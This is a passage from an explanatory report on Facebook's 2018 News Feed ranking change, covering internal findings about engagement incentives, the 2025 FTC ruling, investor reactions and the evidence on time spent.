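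According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, which supports the decision to favour friends. But in repeated surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Zuckerberg had told investors that surveys were the ground truth, and by that standard this was a bad result. Hagey and Horwitz reported that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed the benefits of showing more from close friends.

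Facebook staff said that MSI was encouraging harmful posts, and they proposed several fixes. One was to stop favouring posts that the software expected to spread through long chains of reshares, because reshared posts contained unusually large amounts of misinformation and abuse. Facebook did this for civic and health information in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but she wrote in a memo that Facebook would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

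Facebook also reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction. By 2019, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction's value from 5 points to 1.5, and in September 2020 it announced internally that the value would fall to zero. This was a limited improvement. With the other 2018 values unchanged, ignoring angry reactions would reduce the invented article's score from 471 to 381, still above the family news at 270, because most of the article's points come from comments.

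Facebook defended the change when the documents came out. In Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, a spokesperson said that the goal had been to encourage conversations between family and friends, and that research showed such engagement was better for well-being than the alternative. The spokesperson also said, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." That is a fair answer to anyone who blames Facebook for political division in general, which in many countries is older than the company, but it does not address the narrower claim by Facebook's researchers that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to provoke people. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to addressing that claim when he told the *Journal* that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook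 had a team to limit the damage.

### Friends' posts in 2025

More recent figures come from an antitrust case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook in 2020, alleging that the company, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had illegally kept a monopoly over apps for keeping up with friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). The judge found that Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at content from friends, a share that had fallen by almost a quarter in two years. Friends' original posts make up less than 15% of what people see in the feed, although another company calculation put the figure at 25%, perhaps because it included posts that friends had reshared. Americans now spend most of their time on Facebook watching videos.

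The FTC argued that Meta had neglected friends' posts because it had no serious competition. The court instead blamed the decline in posting. People had moved their personal news into private messages and group chats, and their lists of Facebook friends had filled up with people they no longer knew well. According to one Meta presentation, it was "almost impossible" to increase the number of friends' posts in feeds while public posting was still falling. This explanation helped Meta by clearing it of neglect, but its staff had made similar points in internal documents as well as in court. The explanation also suggests that friends may be talking to one another as much as ever, but outside News Feed.

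By 2025, a shortage of posts was a large part of the problem, and better ranking could do little about it. It is less clear how much each cause mattered in 2018, because TikTok arrived in the United States only that year and Facebook did not add Reels, its own feed of short videos from strangers, until 2021. Since then, Meta has made up for the missing posts with the kind of viewing that Zuckerberg had called passive.

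Users still tell Meta in surveys that they want more posts from friends. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave these surveys less weight than an experiment in which Facebook showed some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Neither change much affected how long people spent on the site. The changes were small, since friends' posts make up 15% of the feed and a 20% increase raises that to only 18%. Zuckerberg had also told investors in 2018 not to rely on time spent as a measure, saying that helping people connect was more important than maximising the hours they spent on Facebook.

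## The predicted fall in time spent and how investors and users reacted

In January, Zuckerberg predicted that time spent on Facebook and "some measures of engagement" would fall but that the remaining time would be "more valuable", according to Fox Business' *Facebook Is Making a Change Zuckerberg Says Will Decrease Engagement*. He also thought the business would benefit in the long run. He did not say how much time spent would fall, which measures of engagement he meant or how long the fall would last, though many news reports described it as short-term.

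Facebook records how long people spend on the site, so it could easily check whether that time fell, as predicted. The prediction that the time would be more valuable is less clear, because an hour could be more valuable to the user, who feels closer to her friends afterwards, or to Facebook, which sells more advertising during it.

### Why time matters to a company that sells advertisements

Facebook places most of its advertisements between the posts in a feed, so its advertising revenue is roughly

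revenue = hours spent × advertisements per hour × price per advertisement

If hours fall by 5% and nothing else changes, revenue falls by 5%. But a rise of about 5.3% in either of the other two terms would make up the loss. Investors therefore needed to know which hours Facebook would lose and how many advertisements people saw during them.

SiliconANGLE's *Facebook tops earnings forecasts, but will site changes slow growth?* (2018) gave the usual view that time on the site ultimately drives advertising revenue. Davies (2018) pointed out in *Users Are Now Spending More Time on Google’s Properties Than Facebook* that frequent visits also give Facebook data for targeting advertisements. But Brian Wieser, an analyst at Pivotal Research, said in BNN Bloomberg's *Google gains on Facebook as Alphabet properties see January traffic jump* (2018) that the amount people consume doesn't necessarily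 determine what a site earns, though it does affect how advertisers feel about the site.

### The share price on 12 January

Facebook's shares fell by $8.40, or 4.47%, to close at $179.37 on the day after the announcement, according to The Georgia Straight's *Facebook share price falls after Mark Zuckerberg overhauls news feed*. Reuters calculated that a fall of about this size would take $23 billion off the company's market value, more than Snap, the owner of Snapchat, was worth. However, Facebook's shares had risen 48% in a year.

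Scott Devitt of the investment bank Stifel downgraded Facebook's shares from "buy" to "hold", citing "too much uncertainty" about what the change would cost. But Joel Kulina, a trader at Wedbush, said some hedge funds had bought more shares that day and had hoped the price would fall further. Both accounts come from a Reuters report that The Express Tribune published as *Facebook changes News Feed, investors click on 'sad'* (2018).

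The optimists thought higher advertising prices would make up for the lost time. Justin Post of Bank of America expected some pressure on the advertising business in 2018 but thought happier users could push prices up (Vanian, 2018, *Everything to Know About Facebook’s Big News Feed Change*). Daniel Ives of GBH Insights called the overhaul the right move for the longer term.

Another, less flattering reason to expect higher prices was that businesses losing their free reach might have to buy advertisements. Eric Schiffer, who advises brands on social media, told Reuters that they would have no choice, and Wieser agreed that this could happen.

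Wieser also questioned whether Facebook was choosing to give up time. The ratings company Nielsen, which measures how long people use websites and apps, found that total hours on Facebook and Messenger were 0.9% lower in August 2017 than a year earlier, and 0.1% lower in September. Wieser speculated that the problems Zuckerberg described "may very well have been driving these declines". Those falls were small, but by November total time was down 4% from a year earlier even though Facebook had 6% more users, according to MediaPost's *2018 Might Not Be Facebook's Year* (2018). MediaPost put the fall per person at 11%, though the other two numbers imply about 9%.

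If Wieser was right, time spent on Facebook was already falling when Zuckerberg predicted that it would fall, so a fall in 2018 would not be enough to show that the new ranking had caused it. This doesn't make the prediction dishonest, since the change could still have reduced time spent further.

### The results of 31 January

Facebook published its results for the last quarter of 2017 less than three weeks after the announcement. The figures that mattered most to the argument about time spent on Facebook come from Facebook (2018) and the call with investors on the afternoon the results came out.

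| Measure | Fourth quarter of 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on Facebook | Total not given | Down about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, because of Facebook's own changes |
| Daily active users, worldwide | 1.40 billion | Up 14% on the year |
| Daily active users, US and Canada | 184 million | Down 700,000 on the previous quarter |
| Revenue | $12.97 billion | Up 47% on the year |
| Average price per advertisement | Not given | Up 43% on the year |
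| Number of advertisements shown | Not given | Up 4% on the year |

Facebook had 1.4 billion daily users, so a reduction of 50 million hours a day came to about two minutes each. If that was 5% of the total, people would otherwise have spent about a billion hours a day on Facebook, or 43 minutes per daily user. The changes brought that down to about 41 minutes.

Facebook's loss of 700,000 daily users in the United States and Canada, its home market, was only 0.4% of the total there, but it was the first fall in the company's history. Chief financial officer David Wehner said the changes had contributed to the fall and that he did not expect it to continue. Worldwide daily users were also slightly below analysts' estimate of 1.41 billion, according to Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage*, while revenue beat their estimate by more than $400 million.

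Almost all the growth in advertising revenue came from higher prices. Prices rose 43% and the number of advertisements rose 4%, which together give growth of about 49%, close to the 48% that Facebook reported. Wehner attributed the higher prices to better targeting and to advertisements that more often led to a sale. With prices rising that fast, users could spend a little less time on Facebook without investors seeing the effect in its revenue.

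### What the 50 million hours measured

Many reports treated the drop of 50 million hours as the first result of the January announcement. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, wrote that use had fallen by that amount since the change in favour of friends and family went into effect. This can't be right, because the quarter ended on 31 December and Zuckerberg announced the change on 11 January. Mosseri wrote that the ranking updates would arrive "over the next few months".

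The lost time came from changes made before the January announcement. Facebook said in its press release that "already last quarter" it had started showing fewer viral videos, and Zuckerberg told investors that that quarter's changes were "largely around video". A *New York Times* report, archived on News Sniffer as *Facebook Aims to Soothe Wall Street Over News Feed Changes*, correctly described the video changes as a precursor and said the January shift had only just started rolling out.

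Zuckerberg's remarks on the call made it easy to attribute the drop to the January update. He described the update, repeated his prediction that time spent would fall, and said "we're already starting to see this play out" before giving the figure for the previous quarter. The two sets of changes did share a purpose. In AllMind's *META Q3 2017 Earnings Call*, he had already said that watching video was too often "just a passive consumption experience". The drop of 50 million hours is therefore reasonable evidence that people spend less time on Facebook when it shows them fewer viral videos. It is not evidence of the effect of moving friends' posts up or rewarding conversation.

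The figure is also Facebook's estimate of how much time its changes had removed, not of how much total time had fallen. The total might have fallen by less than 5%, or even risen, if other things were pushing use up, and it might have fallen by more if users were losing interest anyway. DW's *Facebook usage down, profits up anyhow* (2018) nevertheless reported that the time users spent had fallen by 50 million hours a day.

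Mark May of Citi asked on the call how confident Facebook was that its own changes, rather than something outside its control, had caused the decline. Zuckerberg answered that the company had made several changes to video and would make more, then returned to his reasons for them. He did not explain how Facebook had arrived at the estimate. Facebook could have made a fairly reliable one by withholding the changes from some users and comparing them with the rest, but neither he nor Wehner said it had done this. Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) raised the same doubt and noted that Facebook had not updated its public figure for time spent since early 2016.

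### Whether losing time meant losing money

The shares fell when the results came out, as CBS News reported in *Facebook Users Are Spending Less Time On The Site; Stock Falls 5%*. They recovered that evening, rising to 2% above their closing price after Wehner spoke to analysts, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook posts strong results*. Quartz reported them up 2.5% at the time it published, and Huddleston reported them up 1.3%.

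Wehner argued that Facebook would lose the minutes that earned it the least. The biggest effect would be on passive video, which brings in less advertising revenue per minute. Views of News Feed posts, which determine how many advertisements people see, would change less.

For example, suppose Facebook shows an advertisement after every five items in the feed. Instead of watching two three-minute videos, a user looks at four photos from friends for 15 seconds each. She spends five minutes less on Facebook but passes four items rather than two, so she will reach the next advertisement sooner.

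Chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg made the same point, saying people who look at friends' posts get through more of them, which gives Facebook more chances to show advertisements. She said Facebook wasn't making the change to help or hurt revenue, and that the effect was "certainly not clearly negative". Zuckerberg added that people will put up with an advertisement to see something they care about, but are likely to skip a viral video if an advertisement gets in the way. According to Facebook's transcript of the call, he said time spent interacting with people was "more valuable" than time passively consuming video or news, but the written version that WGBH (2018) quoted has "more profitable" instead.

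The executives expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but they did not expect the company to lose much money. They may even have expected it to make more, if businesses that lost their free reach bought advertisements instead. Michael Pachter, an analyst at Wedbush, accepted their case and told reporters that the declines in engagement "were not meaningful".

There was still some risk, because nobody outside the company could check how much less video earned per minute. The gap might also have narrowed, since Facebook had only recently begun placing advertisements in the middle of videos. Sandberg said the early results were good, with people watching more than 70% of the short advertisements to the end. Less video in News Feed meant fewer places for these advertisements, although Facebook was still paying for programmes on Watch, its separate video section. Zuckerberg also disclosed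 that the changes had reduced the number of daily users in some countries, a more serious loss than two minutes each from people who still visited every day.

Facebook was willing to accept a fall in time spent, at least on video, but it was less willing to lose users. Later in 2018 it brought back some video after daily use fell among Android users in India.

### Users and publishers

There is very little direct evidence of what users thought in early 2018. WNYC's *New Changes Are Coming to Your News Feed* (2018) published three comments from listeners to the New York radio station. A small press welcomed the change because businesses dominated its feed and buried friends' posts. A business owner in New Jersey complained that customers already didn't see his posts unless he advertised. The third listener liked seeing friends and family first but wanted to control the feed herself, and added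 that her relatives' political views were "not going to be all that diverse". Three comments are too few to show how common each reaction was.

RBC Capital Markets polled Facebook users in December 2017, before the announcement. At least a quarter of the American users aged 13 to 35 who responded expected to spend less time on the site over the coming year, according to eMarketer. This supports Wieser's suspicion that people were already drifting away, although people don't always predict their own habits well. The poll doesn't show whether users liked the new feed.

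Usage data from January are not much more helpful, because the new ranking had hardly begun. Davies reported Wieser's finding that Facebook had 16.3% of the time people spent on digital media that month, about two percentage points less than a year earlier, while Google's share had risen three points to 27.4%. Facebook's share could fall just because people were watching more YouTube. Laura Hazard Owen of Nieman Lab had predicted on the night of the announcement that the changes would "not seem drastic to many users", since a lot of people saw little news in their feeds anyway.

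Publishers had more to lose and complained more loudly. John Ridding, the chief executive of the *Financial Times*, welcomed efforts to support trusted news but said publishers needed more, particularly a way to sell subscriptions on the platforms, according to Fortune's *Why Facebook Could Lose Up to $23 Billion in Market Cap Today* (2018). The journalism professor Jeff Jarvis hoped Facebook would not use the change to extract advertising money from media companies, and wished it would help people get to know strangers rather than just connect them with those they already knew and agreed with. Wieser told *Fortune* that any publisher that had not yet started relying less on Facebook was "definitely" doing so now.

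### Time spent after the announcement

On the next call with investors, in April 2018, Zuckerberg said he saw early signs of success. People were passively watching less video and doing more of "some types of sharing", according to AllMind's *META Q1 2018 Earnings Call*. This fits the prediction, but he didn't say which types of sharing had increased or by how much, and the prepared remarks gave no new figure for time spent.

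The business figures were more precise and supported the executives' case. Revenue rose 49% from a year earlier. The number of advertisements shown grew by 8%, twice the rate of the previous quarter, and their average price rose 39%. These figures include Instagram, which was growing quickly, so they don't prove that News Feed was earning more per hour, but they gave investors no sign that less passive video was hurting revenue. Daily users in the United States and Canada also returned to 185 million in the first quarter and stayed there through September, according to Morningstar's *Facebook investors skittish as user growth continues to slow*.

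Outside estimates suggest that time spent did fall in 2018, at least in the United States. Inside Outdoor's *Average Time Spent on Social Media Declines* gave an estimated average of 38 minutes a day for American adults who used Facebook, down three minutes from 2017. Nielsen's data also showed a fall, although reports of Wieser's analysis disagree on the figures. Business Insider's *Facebook is losing its grip on users' attention* reported a fall of almost 7% in a year for the main social network. Marketing Dive reported a fall of 7% in September for all the company's apps together, including Instagram, and of about 20% per person for Facebook itself. In October, the fall per person was only 10%, according to MediaPost's *Time Spent Per Facebook User Erodes 10% In October, Other Platforms Ascendant*. People's habits are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so the direction of these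 figures is more reliable than their size.

Zuckerberg was therefore probably right that time spent would fall, but it is much less clear that the new ranking was the reason. The Nielsen figures were already falling in late 2017, before the announcement, and the 10% drop per person in October 2018 is about the same as the one MediaPost had reported for the year to November 2017. In March 2018, news also broke that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and in May new European privacy rules took effect, which Wehner had warned might reduce the number of users there. Separating these possible causes would require comparing time spent by people with and without the new ranking, and Facebook did not publish such a comparison.

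Axios' *Media Trends* reported in January 2018 that Facebook would stop using time spent as a measure of success and look at engagement such as comments instead. But by October, Zuckerberg was betting the company's future on video and on stories, which are posts that disappear after a day, according to TechCentral's *Zuckerberg looks beyond the news feed for Facebook’s future* (2018). He warned investors that video and stories might draw people away from News Feed and earn less than it did.
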